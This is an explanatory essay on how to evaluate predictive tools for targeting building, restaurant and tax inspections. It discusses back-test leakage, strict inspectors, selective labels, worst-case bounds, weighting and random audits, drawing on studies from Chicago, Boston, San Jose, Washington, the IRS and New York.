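The analysts left complaint-based inspections out of the training and the test. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, explain that the city wanted to avoid the bias in complaints. Research elsewhere had found, for example, that residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. The choice was reasonable for a tool that schedules routine visits, but the seven-day figure therefore doesn't measure how the model compares with complaints. The orderings that Kannan and colleagues compare also don't include a simple rule, such as visiting restaurants with a past critical violation first.

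### Strict inspectors and risky restaurants

The strongest predictor in Chicago's model was the inspector's group. To protect inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six groups named after colours. Inspectors in the purple group recorded a critical violation at about 41% of their visits, compared with about 2.5% for the brown group. Having an inspector from the purple group multiplied the predicted odds of a violation by 4.7, while a past critical or serious violation raised them by about half at most.

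Kannan and colleagues describe the variable as the group of the inspector who made the restaurant's *previous* visit. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, treat it as the group of the inspector making the visit being predicted. The city's own list of predictors includes "inspector assigned", which fits the second reading better. On either reading, two equally clean kitchens could get very different scores because of which inspectors were sent to them.

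Most of the difference between the purple and brown groups' rates comes from the inspectors, not from purple inspectors having dirtier restaurants. When Singh and colleagues looked only at restaurants that inspectors from more than one group had visited, the rates hardly changed, at 40% for purple and 2.5% for brown. Some inspectors may prefer to teach an owner how to fix a problem instead of citing it.

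Differences in how strictly inspectors record violations can make an uninformative model look excellent in a back-test. In an invented example, two inspectors each visit 200 equally risky restaurants. The strict one records 80 critical violations and the lenient one 5. In a random order, the first 200 visits would be expected to include about 42 of the 85 violations. If a model puts all the strict inspector's visits first, the first 200 include 80 violations, or 94%, although the model contains no information about restaurants.

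Something like this happened in Chicago, where all 99 restaurants that Kannan and colleagues count in the purple group were among the model's first 234 visits. The order would also have been hard to carry out, since a few strict inspectors would have had to make most of the early visits while their lenient colleagues waited. Because the groups worked in different parts of the city, inspectors in two of Chicago's nine regions would have reached critical violations at least ten days later than the city average.

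Singh and colleagues repeated the test over 16 periods of 60 days and tried several repairs. Removing the inspector variable and retraining the model was not enough, because other variables, such as those tied to location, partly carried the same information. A better repair was to let the model reorder visits only within each group of inspectors, so that each group made as many visits per day as before. This order was slower than the city's version but faster than the one inspectors had actually followed. The seven-day gain therefore seems to come partly from identifying risky restaurants and partly from identifying strict inspectors. An evaluator elsewhere can separate the two effects by ranking visits inspector by inspector and adding up the results.

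The back-test also assumed that inspectors would have found the same violations if they had visited on a different date. If an inspector found warm chicken on 20 October, for example, the analysts assumed that the chicken would also have been warm on 5 September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this assumption for temperature violations, which were more frequent in summer and include the most common critical violation. The assumption is safer for lasting problems, such as a missing sink.

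They then looked for signs of improvement after the city started using the model in January 2015. If inspectors were catching problems sooner, the share of complaint-based inspections that found a violation should have fallen or stayed the same. It rose, as did the share for routine inspections. Health department staff suggested that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state, could explain the rise. The later records therefore neither confirm nor contradict the result of the back-test.

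### Boston: predictions made before the inspections

A 2015 tournament in Boston avoided leakage because competitors submitted their models before the test inspections took place. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing City Government*, gave the public records of 34,879 past hygiene inspections and Yelp reviews of the same restaurants. More than 700 people signed up, and 23 of them submitted a total of 36 final algorithms. *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd to Increase Capacity for Data Science* (2016) explains that competitors had to predict the result for every restaurant on every day of the test period because nobody knew where the inspectors would go next. Over the next six weeks, the city inspected 364 restaurants in its usual way, and the organisers scored the algorithms against what inspectors found.

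The score was the average error across all 364 restaurants, so an algorithm could improve its score by separating good kitchens from excellent ones as well as by finding the bad ones. Glaeser and colleagues also calculated a measure more useful to the city, which counted a minor violation as 1 point, a major one as 2 and a severe one as 5. Inspectors had found violations worth 3,604 points. The researchers estimated that the same number of visits would have yielded 5,406 points if the winning algorithm had chosen them and 4,756 if the runner-up had, gains of 50% and 32% that are usually rounded to "30% to 50%".

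The estimate is weaker than the tournament's design suggests. The sealed predictions show how accurate the algorithms were for the 364 restaurants that inspectors chose, but the estimated gain is for the 364 that the algorithm would have picked from all the restaurants in the data. Apart from any overlap between the two sets, nobody inspected the algorithm's picks in those six weeks, so the 5,406 points are a prediction. Picking the restaurants with the highest predictions also tends to select those whose risk the algorithm has overestimated, which would make the predicted total too high. Minor violations made up 44% of the points that inspectors found, so even a true gain of 50% in points need not mean 50% more violations that are severe. Glaeser and colleagues treated the figure as provisional and were already testing the algorithms in a field experiment.

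### San Jose: a model against a tier system

San Jose's analysts faced a more demanding comparison because the city already used a simple rule, with tiers based on past inspections and violations. Data Science for Social Good used inspections from 2016 and early 2017 to compare the model with the period when the tiers were in use. It concluded that the model and the tiers together would find more than the tiers alone.

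The model had two plausible advantages over the tiers. It could update its scores whenever new records arrived, while the city reassigned tiers only every three to six years. It also used facts that the city didn't use to assign tiers, such as building permits. More than half of the buildings with the highest predicted risk had no permit from the past five years, compared with just under 30% of the others. Every apartment building needs some work in that time, so a missing permit suggests either neglect or work done without permission.

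A rule can also improve. City of San José's *Inspection Service Tiers* now describes a tier system that counts verified complaints as well as violations, and in which owners in the best tier inspect their own buildings and pay lower fees. Anyone repeating the comparison today would need to use the current rule.

Before the planned field test, the analysts drew up two lists of 400 properties, one from the model and one from the city's existing method. About half the properties were on both lists, so any difference between the methods had to come from the other 200 or so on each. If the hit rate were 65% on the model's full list and 60% on the city's, the model would have 20 more findings, and its hit rate on the 200 properties that only it chose would be 10 points higher than the city's on its own 200. Evaluators should check the overlap early, which takes little effort, because even a very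 good model cannot add much if the two lists are nearly identical.

### Santa Clara County in 2026

Bhat and colleagues report two tests of their restaurant tool, which differ greatly in scale. The first used 7,953 routine inspections in Santa Clara County, California, from July 2025 onward, and the tool relied only on inspection history. It reduced the points a restaurant had lost at its latest inspection by 1% a day, so the restaurant's risk score halved about every 69 days. This is an odd assumption, because in both the Chicago and San Jose models, risk rises with time since the last visit.

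| Method | Places inspected | Major violations caught | Lift | Average days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest since last visit first | 100% | 89.7% | 0.9 | 329.7 |
| Simple rule: last score below 90 | 36% | 65.0% | 1.8 | 312.3 |
| Tool, from inspection history | 30% | 49.0% | 1.6 | 260.7 |

The tool's main result was finding major violations an average of 69 days sooner than visiting restaurants in order of time since their last inspection. But it used 30% of the visits and missed half the violations. A missed violation has no detection date, so the averages presumably cover only the violations each method caught, which are different sets. A method can therefore have a shorter average detection time because it finds the easy half of the violations quickly and misses the rest.

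The simple rule seems to have done better than the tool. It caught 65% of major violations by inspecting 36% of the places. Inspecting a random five-sixths of those places would have matched the tool's budget of 30% and caught about 54% of major violations on average, compared with the tool's 49%. This is hard to see in the table of results because each method has a different budget.

The second test added customer reviews, which a language model sorted into safety risks and irrelevant remarks. Bhat and colleagues tested the tool on eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. The tool flagged none of the eight from inspection history alone. With reviews, it flagged seven, on average 117 days before closure. It also flagged two of six comparison restaurants that had stayed open, so its precision was 78% (7 of 9).

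Eight cases are too few to estimate how often early warning would work, though they can show that it is possible. The Wilson interval is 53% to 98% for 7 out of 8, and about 10% to 70% for 2 out of 6. The researchers also tuned the tool on the same eight closures. The 78% depends on a sample in which more than half the restaurants were closed, which isn't true of any county. If 10 of 1,000 restaurants were heading for closure, and the tool flagged seven-eighths of them and a third of the rest, it would flag about 339 restaurants, of which fewer than 3% would close. Vermin are also a favourable test case. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) summarises research on New York restaurants in which reviews were informative about pests and spoiled food but revealed little about less visible violations.

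Seven of the eight closed restaurants had scored below 90 at their last inspection, so the simple rule from the first test would have selected them without any reviews. Bhat and colleagues conclude instead that inspection history could not have anticipated the closures. However, the rule is imprecise, since it selects more than a third of the county's restaurants. Testing both methods on the six comparison restaurants would not establish which is more precise, because the researchers chose those restaurants for their high scores.

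### What a back-test can establish

A good back-test can show that a ranking would have ordered the inspected places better than the agency did, or than a simple rule would have. It can also rule out a tool before a field trial. If a model cannot beat a list of past violations on the agency's own records, a trial would probably waste inspectors' time.

A test on past inspections cannot give the tool's hit rate for places that nobody inspected. Data Science for Social Good's *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections* describes a model for Paterson, New Jersey, that picked 100 properties a month for the year to June 2026. The fire department had inspected only 344 of these 1,200 properties, and 29% of those inspected, about 100, had a severe violation. The hit rate for the full list could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 856 properties had a severe violation, to 80%,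 if all of them did. The model's picks included 66% of the severe violations that the department found that year, compared with 56% for the best simple rule. This comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because a list that happens to resemble the department's own choices will contain more known violations.

A back-test also cannot show what inspectors would find on a new date or using a new list. In Washington, D.C., inspectors visited 260 rental properties where a model had predicted violations and found violations at 24% of them, compared with 50% in random inspections. The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict housing code violations?* gives possible reasons, including that inspectors could see only the outsides of the buildings, but the team could not determine the cause. The city did not adopt the model.

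Bhat and colleagues faced a similar limit with one of the restaurants that their tool flagged but the county never closed. Its score rose from 84 to 100 at a follow-up inspection. The owner may have fixed a real problem, or the reviews may have been wrong, and the records fit both explanations. They call for a prospective trial to distinguish between the two, in which the county sends inspectors to some of the flagged restaurants, withholds the flags on others, and compares what inspectors find.

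## Allowing for who was inspected in the past

An agency learns the condition of a building only when an inspector goes there. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes known only where someone chose to look. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person.

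Missing outcomes are a problem mainly because agencies don't choose places at random. Inspectors have reasons for their choices, and the database records only some of them. For example, an inspector may have noticed a broken window or recognised the landlord's name without writing it down.

Suppose 500 buildings in the invented city have identical records, with the same age and size and one past violation. Inspectors drive past all of them, enter the 100 that look neglected, and find serious violations in 40. Another 40 of the 400 buildings they pass by also have serious violations. A model trained on these inspections gives all 500 buildings a 40% chance of a serious violation, although the true share is 16% (80 of 500). A back-test will not expose the mistake if inspectors choose buildings the same way the next year, because they will again find serious violations in about 40% of the buildings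 they enter, as the model predicted.

More data on inspected buildings does not correct for how those buildings were chosen. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that as the number of inspected cases grows, a model's measured error approaches its error among inspected cases, which can differ from its error in the whole population. An evaluator cannot fix this by marking the tool down by a standard amount, because the measured error can be too high or too low. Uninspected buildings may be worse than inspected ones if inspectors avoid hostile owners, or if tenants in the worst buildings seldom complain.

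Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, met the same problem as a student while advising a company that made small loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls that he could easily check the loans that officers had approved and the model would have refused, because the company had the repayment records. He could not check the loans that officers had refused and the model would have approved. Similarly, an agency can use past inspections to see what it would lose by skipping places it used to visit, but not what it would gain at places it has never visited, which is where any added findings have to come from.

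### Rats in Washington, D.C.

The Lab @ DC, the city research team that tested the rental-housing model, also built a model to find rat infestations that nobody had reported. Requests for rat control through 311 had risen from 2,123 in fiscal year 2015 to 5,015 in 2017. After a request, pest controllers usually search the whole block for burrows, poison any they find and close them with dirt. They found burrows in 46% of inspections between August 2015 and August 2017.

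Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018), in *A Cautionary Tail*, estimated the chance that inspectors answering a request would find burrows on a given census block within three months. Because people in some areas use 311 less than people elsewhere, they left past complaints out of the model's inputs and used conditions that suit rats, such as crowded housing, old buildings, alleys in poor condition, sewer grates and parks. But the outcomes still came from inspections that followed complaints, and fewer than 30% of the city's blocks had produced a complaint in the two years studied.

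For each month from August 2016 to August 2017, the researchers back-tested the model by training it on earlier months and comparing its predictions with the results of inspections over the next three months. They measured precision among the 100 highest-ranked blocks because the rat-control team could manage 100 extra inspections. On average, about 74% of those blocks had burrows, 1.6 times the 46% rate for all complaint-based inspections.

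In October and November 2017, inspectors visited 100 blocks that the researchers had chosen from the model's predictions, whether or not anyone had complained. They found burrows at 48% of them. The researchers also compared the model with the results of new 311 requests during the same weeks.

| Predicted chance of burrows | Hit rate after new 311 requests | Hit rate in the field test |
|---|---|---|
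| 50% to 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 80% to 90% | 74% | 46% |

The model was still accurate for blocks where someone had complained. But in the field test, burrows were no more common on blocks with high scores than on blocks with middling ones. Casey and colleagues attribute this to how the city's data were generated, and selective labels would explain it. A call to 311 is itself evidence of rats, so the model learned how likely burrows were *given that someone had called*. Two blocks with equally bad alleys get the same score even if residents have seen rats on only one of them. Removing complaints from the inputs could not solve this, because complaints still determined which blocks had outcomes to learn from.

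The field test's use of code enforcement officers, who are trained to spot rats but are not certified pest controllers, may also have contributed. By chance, 25 of the 100 blocks also received a 311 request during the test, so pest controllers inspected them separately. Pest controllers found burrows at 16 of these blocks and code officers at 14, but the two teams disagreed about 8. Code officers recorded no burrows at 5 blocks where pest controllers found them, and recorded burrows at 3 where pest controllers did not.

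If code officers made errors at those rates throughout the test, a true rise from 56% to 74% would appear in their records as a rise from about 53% to 60%. Chance could easily hide a rise that small among 100 blocks. The flat result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though 25 blocks are too few to estimate error rates well. Some of the disagreements may also have been real changes, since pest controllers close the burrows they find.

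The low hit rate is harder to explain away. If the 100 blocks covered the range of scores evenly, the model predicted burrows at about 70 of them. Code officers found burrows at 48, and scaling that up by the ratio of the two teams' totals (16 to 14) gives only about 55. The same 25 blocks also slightly support the explanation based on complaints. Code officers found burrows at 14 of the 25 blocks with a new request (56%) and at 34 of the 75 without one (45%), although a gap of that size could be chance.

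The test cannot show whether the model was better than no model. To avoid wasting visits, the researchers tested only blocks with predicted chances between 50% and 90%, so they learned nothing about low-scoring blocks or the base rate. A hit rate of 48% would be a lift of 2.4 if 20% of all blocks in Washington had burrows, but a lift of 1 if 48% did. The 46% from past inspections cannot serve as the base rate because it describes blocks where someone complained. A few dozen visits to blocks drawn at random from the whole city would have helped to estimate it.

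### The range of possible hit rates

When a field test is not yet possible, an evaluator can at least calculate how wrong the back-test might be. Suppose inspectors in the invented city visited 60 of the tool's top 200 buildings and found serious violations at 30. The hit rate among the inspected buildings is 50%. As with Paterson's list, the limits for the whole list depend on whether none or all of the other 140 have violations:

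- lowest possible precision = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%
- highest possible precision = (30 + 140) ÷ 200 = 85%

The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of the list is uninspected. Statisticians call 15% and 85% worst-case bounds. Unlike a confidence interval, they don't account for chance, and the range between them narrows only when inspectors visit more of the list.

Bounds on recall are even wider, because they also depend on uninspected buildings outside the top 200. The city found 296 violations in its 1,200 inspections and left 8,800 buildings uninspected, 8,660 of them outside the top 200. Recall could be as low as 0.3% (30 ÷ 8,956) if all 8,660 have violations and the 140 uninspected buildings in the top 200 have none. It could be as high as 39% (170 ÷ 436) in the opposite case.

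An agency can rarely make a decision from a range of 15% to 85%, so an evaluator has to add an assumption. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, do this by limiting how far uninspected cases may differ from inspected ones with the same records. In their notation, adapted to inspections:

- δ = violation rate among uninspected places − violation rate among inspected places with the same records

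Setting δ to zero assumes that inspectors knew nothing useful beyond what is in the database. Allowing δ to take any possible value brings back the worst-case bounds. Most evaluators will want an assumption in between, such as that the violation rate at uninspected places is 50% to 100% of the rate at inspected ones.

| Assumption about the 140 uninspected buildings | Violations among them | Precision of the top 200 |
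|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 140 | 15% to 85% |
| Between half the inspected rate and the full rate | 35 to 70 | 32.5% to 50% |
| Same rate as inspected buildings | 70 | 50% |

The reliability of the middle row depends on the reason for choosing "half". That reason could come from an outcome that the city records whether or not it inspects, such as fires. Rambachan and colleagues call this a proxy outcome. For instance, a lender may know whether people it turned down failed to repay a credit card elsewhere. The simplest version of the method assumes that the proxy agrees with the true outcome equally often in selected and unselected cases. Fire records would not meet that condition if inspections led owners to repair their wiring, because the inspections would then have changed the proxy.

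An evaluator can also calculate how large δ would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. A standard analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden difference between funded and unfunded applicants would have to be to make that gap disappear. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

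### Comparing the list with current practice

An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know whether the tool would find more than current practice does. It does not need to know the tool's exact precision. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparing the two methods can give a clearer answer than estimating the tool's precision. ("Confounding" here means that past decisions depended on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome.) Cases that both methods would treat alike cannot make one better than the other, so uncertainty about those cases does not affect the comparison.

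Suppose instead that the invented city made only 200 inspections in the period. Inspectors found 30 violations in the 60 buildings that are also on the tool's list, and 26 in the other 140. Following the tool would mean missing those 26 violations but finding any in the 140 buildings on its list that nobody has inspected. The result could be anything from 26 fewer violations to 114 more. The violation rate in the 60 shared buildings is 50%. If the rate in the uninspected buildings is between half that and the same, the tool finds between 9 and 44 more violations than current practice. It finds fewer only if the rate in the uninspected buildings is below 19%. An inspector who knows the area may be able to say whether that is likely, and a few visits would test it.

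Guerdan and colleagues applied their method to about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a care programme. The doctors had used a risk score along with their own judgement, and the researchers asked whether the score alone would do as well. They measured what share of the patients left out of the programme were correctly left out. When they bounded each method's result separately and subtracted, the ranges were too wide to reach a conclusion for most groups of patients. Once they removed the uncertainty common to both methods, the score alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, so the example illustrates the method but does not evaluate the actual programme.

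Guerdan and colleagues prove that their method narrows the range for recall but not for precision. Precision counts only selected places, so places that neither the tool nor the existing approach selects add no uncertainty to a comparison of precision.

The healthcare result also depended on assuming a limit to how much unrecorded facts could have changed a patient's odds of selection. Rambachan and colleagues object that such limits are hard to choose when people made the past decisions, since few analysts can say how much a doctor's private impression mattered. They prefer to limit the outcomes directly, as in the table above. For inspections, their approach seems easier to discuss with staff, who are more likely to have an opinion about how bad unvisited buildings are than about odds ratios.

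### Weighting by the chance of inspection

Weighting replaces the range with a single estimate but requires stronger assumptions. Each inspected place is given a weight of 1 divided by its chance of inspection, so that it also represents similar places that inspectors did not visit.

Suppose 50 of the tool's top 200 buildings had a violation in the past three years, and inspectors visited most of those 50 but few of the other 150.

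| Top 200 buildings | Buildings | Inspected | Violations found | Weight | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent violation | 50 | 40 | 24 | 1.25 | 30 |
| No recent violation | 150 | 20 | 6 | 7.5 | 45 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30 | | 75 |

The weighted estimate of precision is 37.5% (75 ÷ 200), compared with 50% among the inspected buildings. The weighted estimate depends heavily on a few visits. If inspectors had found 4 violations instead of 6 in the second group, it would have been 30%.

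The method assumes that inspectors in effect chose at random among places with the same records. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that, if this assumption holds, they can calculate exactly how accurate and how fair an algorithm could be. Without it, they can usually give only a range. Even then, when an existing yes-or-no rule is provably inferior, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

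Weighting also requires every place to have had some chance of inspection, since no weight can make up for missing data on a kind of building that inspectors never enter. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easiest to dismiss never appear in the data.

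Their alternative is to trust the experts where they agree. If several experienced people would all pass over a case, the analyst fills in the missing outcome by assuming they were right. This may work for doctors who can see that a patient is healthy. It is riskier for buildings, given the Chelsea inspector's remark that many nice-looking homes have violations. It would also prevent the analyst from showing that a tool can find what inspectors overlook, which is usually why an agency wants one.

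### Inspectors who inspect more readily

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. In the bail example, a lenient judge releases more people, so more outcomes are known. The researchers start with the people released by the most lenient judge and count those the algorithm ranks riskiest as detained until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare the algorithm's results with the stricter judge's.

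Suppose an agency randomly divides 2,000 buildings between two inspectors, Ana and Ben. Ana visits 400 of her 1,000 and finds 100 violations. Ben visits 200 of his and finds 60, a hit rate of 30%. The evaluator ranks Ana's 400 buildings with the tool and keeps the top 200. If they include 75 violations, their hit rate is 37.5%, higher than Ben's for the same number of visits. The evaluator doesn't have to guess any missing outcomes, because Ana visited every building the tool ranked. But the result reflects Ana's judgement as well as the tool, because the ranking left out the 600 buildings she skipped.

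Chen and colleagues set out the assumptions behind such comparisons. The inspectors must receive similar places, as they would under random assignment. They must differ in how readily they inspect. And the choice of inspector must affect the records only through the decision to inspect. Chicago's restaurant inspections would not meet the first and third conditions, because the inspectors worked in different parts of the city and differed in how strictly they recorded violations. In a contraction test there, an inspector who writes down more violations could appear to be better at choosing which restaurants to inspect.

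Chen and colleagues also show that the method can establish little about places that nobody visited. Ana made 200 more visits than Ben and found 40 more violations, so her extra visits had a hit rate of 20%. Their formula would put the base rate for all the buildings at 20%, but only if whatever makes Ana and Ben choose differently is unrelated to the risk of a violation. They call such conditions "overly strong", and the conditions would fail if inspectors visited the worst-looking places first. Without the condition, the base rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 600 buildings Ana didn't visit have violations, to 70%, if all of them do.

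Using both inspectors' results can narrow a range further than using only the results of the one who inspects most. D'Amour explains a method for combining them that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose the tool picks 200 buildings from each of two similar areas. In the first area, past visits found violations in 30 of the picks and none in 20, so precision is between 15% and 90%. In the second, they found violations in 15 and none in 45, so precision is between 7.5% and 77.5%. If the areas are alike, both ranges apply to each area, and precision is between 15% and 77.5%. This range is still wide, and it doesn't account for chance differences between the areas.

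### When a tool learns from its own choices

Selective labels become a greater danger once an agency starts using a tool, because the tool then determines which places are inspected and so where new outcomes are recorded. Suppose the tool estimates from old records that 12% of buildings in the north of a city have violations and 8% in the south, but the true rate in the south is 20%. Following the tool, the agency sends every inspector north. They find violations at 12% of the buildings, as predicted, and the agency retrains the tool on the results. The new data include no buildings in the south, so they cannot correct the estimate there, however many times the agency repeats this.

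Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the error from such retraining can be as large as the model's settings allow, even if the population never changes. In their example, everyone would repay a loan. One group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%, and the model can either treat them alike or favour the smaller one. With complete data, it would learn to treat them alike. But if it starts out favouring the smaller group even slightly, it lends only to that group, all those borrowers repay, and retraining moves it to the most extreme preference it can express. The example is artificial and shows only that retraining can go badly wrong, not that it usually does.

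Their remedy is to keep the rejected cases in the training data and assume the worst about them within stated limits. In simulated lending, this gave results close to those of retraining with every outcome known. As with the bounds above, the benefit depends on how good the limits are.

Insurers have a similar problem when they investigate claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims that look most fraudulent can lead a model to the wrong conclusions. One alternative is to select claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. Investigators would still spend most of their time on suspicious claims, but they would occasionally check one that the model rates as unlikely to be fraudulent.

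### A share of random inspections

Random selection solves the problem because the agency knows each place's chance of inspection and no one's hunch can affect it. Weighting then works without any assumption about what inspectors noticed. The agency can still train the model on places that inspectors choose in other ways, and use the randomly selected places to check the model's predictions for everywhere else.

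A small number of visits can be enough if the evaluator chooses them from the highly ranked buildings that haven't been inspected. In the earlier example, 140 of the tool's top 200 buildings were uninspected, and precision could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. Suppose inspectors visit 40 of the 140, drawn by lottery, and find violations at 14. That rate of 35% implies violations at about 49 of the 140. Adding the 30 already found gives 79 of 200, for an estimated precision of 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 50%, a range of about 21 points, compared with 70 before the visits.

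These visits would not reveal the base rate or recall. If the invented city used 10% of its 1,200 inspections for a random sample of all its buildings, it would expect to find 12 violations in 120 visits, with an interval from about 5% to 15%. The cost depends on which inspections the city gives up. Replacing 120 complaint-based inspections, with their hit rate of 28%, would lose about 22 violations a year, or 7% of the city's total. Replacing 120 of its routine inspections would lose nothing, because they find violations at only 8% of buildings. Most agencies with a rota could therefore start by turning part of it into a lottery. (A trial that compares two ways of choosing also uses random assignment, but for a different purpose.)

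### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used both random and targeted audits. Each year it audits about 15,000 tax returns drawn at random within groups such as income bands, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It chooses most other audits for the extra tax they are likely to find. One of its main scoring systems learns only from the random audits, so the IRS's past choices of whom to target do not bias the scores.

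Random audits are unpopular because many of them fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether a single set of audits could both recover money and measure unpaid tax. They avoided the problem of selective labels by using the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population in which every outcome was known. Each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, received the results a year later, and estimated the average underpayment in the whole population. The researchers repeated the simulation with 20 different samples of the data.

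| Method of choosing 600 audits a year | Tax recovered | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, with 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random in proportion to risk | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

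Making 10% of the audits random reduced the bias by more than half. It also lowered the amount of money recovered by about 5%, but a drop that small could be due to chance. The first three methods each recovered more than three times as much money as purely random audits.

Henderson and colleagues developed the method in the third row. It sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, picks higher-risk bins with higher probability, and draws returns at random within each bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so weighting removes the bias. The researchers favour this method because the law and government guidance have pushed the IRS to produce unbiased estimates.

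An inspection agency without that obligation might choose differently. The estimates from risk-proportional selection were right on average but varied so much that any single one was likely to be far off. Their typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 15% for all-random audits and 10% for the version that chose 10% of its audits at random and used a model to fill in the returns that nobody audited. Using the random 10% alone, only 60 audits a year, gave a spread of 37%. A small agency would need to pool several years of random inspections to measure the base rate well from those inspections alone. A model's bias, unlike chance variation, may not average out over time.

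The simulation offers little support for the fear that a tool will get stuck repeating its past choices. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money, even after years of retraining. But conditions were favourable, because the first two years of audits were entirely random, which gave the model a fair picture of the population, and a different set of returns arrived every year. Henderson and colleagues warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. A city that starts from complaint records and ranks the same buildings each year has neither advantage, so it has more reason to choose some inspections at random.

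Inspectors also cannot always get inside the places they draw, a problem the simulation left out. Suppose a city draws 120 homes at random, enters 90 and finds violations at 9. Those figures give a base rate of 10%, but only if violations are equally common in the other 30 homes. Without that assumption, the share of the 120 with a violation could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%. Return visits at other times of day would narrow the range, but replacing each home inspectors could not enter with the one next door would bring the selection problem back.

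## Comparing targeted inspections with complaint-based ones

Agencies often defend a ranking tool by comparing two hit rates, one for targeted inspections and one for complaint-based ones. New York's City Hall did this in 2011, when it reported that 40% of the buildings picked by its new tool needed to be vacated, compared with a usual 3%. Both figures may be correct, but a complaint affects which building is inspected, how soon the visit happens, whether the agency may skip it and how much of the building the inspector looks at.

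### What a complaint adds

The value of a complaint depends on what the person making it could see. The Mayor's Office of Data Analytics' *NYC by the Numbers* (2013) contrasts reports of broken streetlights, which are almost always right, with reports of illegal conversions, which are homes that a landlord has split into more units than the law allows. Neighbours often report a conversion without ever having been inside, because they have noticed piles of rubbish, strangers coming and going, or building work without a permit on display. Fewer than 8% of these complaints lead inspectors to a home so dangerous that people have to leave.

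The City of New York's *Mayor's Management Report* (2012) shows how much the results of Department of Buildings inspections varied with the reason for the visit.

| Reason for the visit, fiscal year 2012 | Share with a violation |
|---|---|
| Accident or other incident | 77.1% |
| Complaint that an owner failed to maintain a building | 66.2% |
| Complaint of an illegal conversion (homes entered only) | 53.5% |
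| Complaint of an unsafe façade or falling debris | 47.9% |
| Complaint of building work after hours | 3.1% |

An average over all complaints would depend largely on that year's mix of complaints. A tool meant to find badly maintained buildings has to beat the 66% for complaints about maintenance, not the 3% for complaints about after-hours work, which has probably stopped by the time an inspector arrives.

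People usually complain when they notice a problem, whereas a risk score describes a building's condition over months or years. A complaint is therefore most useful in the first few days and loses much of its value if the agency responds slowly. In the fiscal year ending in June 2011, only half of New York's illegal-conversion complaints received a first response within 60 days. A low hit rate for complaints may partly reflect slow responses.

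The law can also lower the hit rate for complaint-based inspections. New York's department must inspect within 40 business days of a non-emergency complaint, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Queens Quality of Life Unit* (2013). The complaint hit rate therefore includes inspections prompted by weak complaints, while a tool's hit rate covers only the places it ranks highest.

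Inspectors may also search less of the building after a complaint, as they once did in Syracuse. Suppose inspectors at another agency confirm the reported fault on 28% of complaint visits, and on another 10% they miss a different serious violation because they check only for the reported fault. A full checklist would raise the hit rate for complaint visits to 38% without any change in the buildings. If the agency used the checklist only on targeted visits, it would credit the tool with violations found because of the checklist.

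### New York's illegal-conversion model

In spring 2011, fires in two illegally converted buildings in the Bronx and Brooklyn killed five people. Council speaker Christine Quinn told a hearing that June that the city had received complaints about both buildings but had failed to respond effectively (Quinn (2011), in *Access Denied*, opening statement). City Hall set up a task force, and a small analytics team under Michael Flowers built a model for it.

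The team, which later became the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, set out to predict which buildings with illegal-conversion complaints were most likely to catch fire. It combined five years of fire records with data on buildings from 19 city agencies. In Computerwoche's *How Big Data Save Lives in New York City*, Flowers lists warning signs that include construction before the 1938 building code, a foreclosure or tax lien, earlier complaints and a poor neighbourhood. The team compared each new complaint with the combined records and sent the top 5% to inspectors as urgent.

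The Habitat Group's *Bloomberg Unveils New Approach to Target Illegal Conversions* (2011) reports City Hall's results from a pilot. About 40% of the buildings that met the task force's criteria were illegal conversions that needed a vacate order (an order to empty all or part of a building), compared with a citywide average of 3%. The task force had also changed how inspectors worked. Joint teams from the fire and buildings departments visited within 48 hours of the model identifying a complaint, and the city was ready to seek a warrant if they could not get in. Ordinary buildings inspectors had gotten in about half the time.

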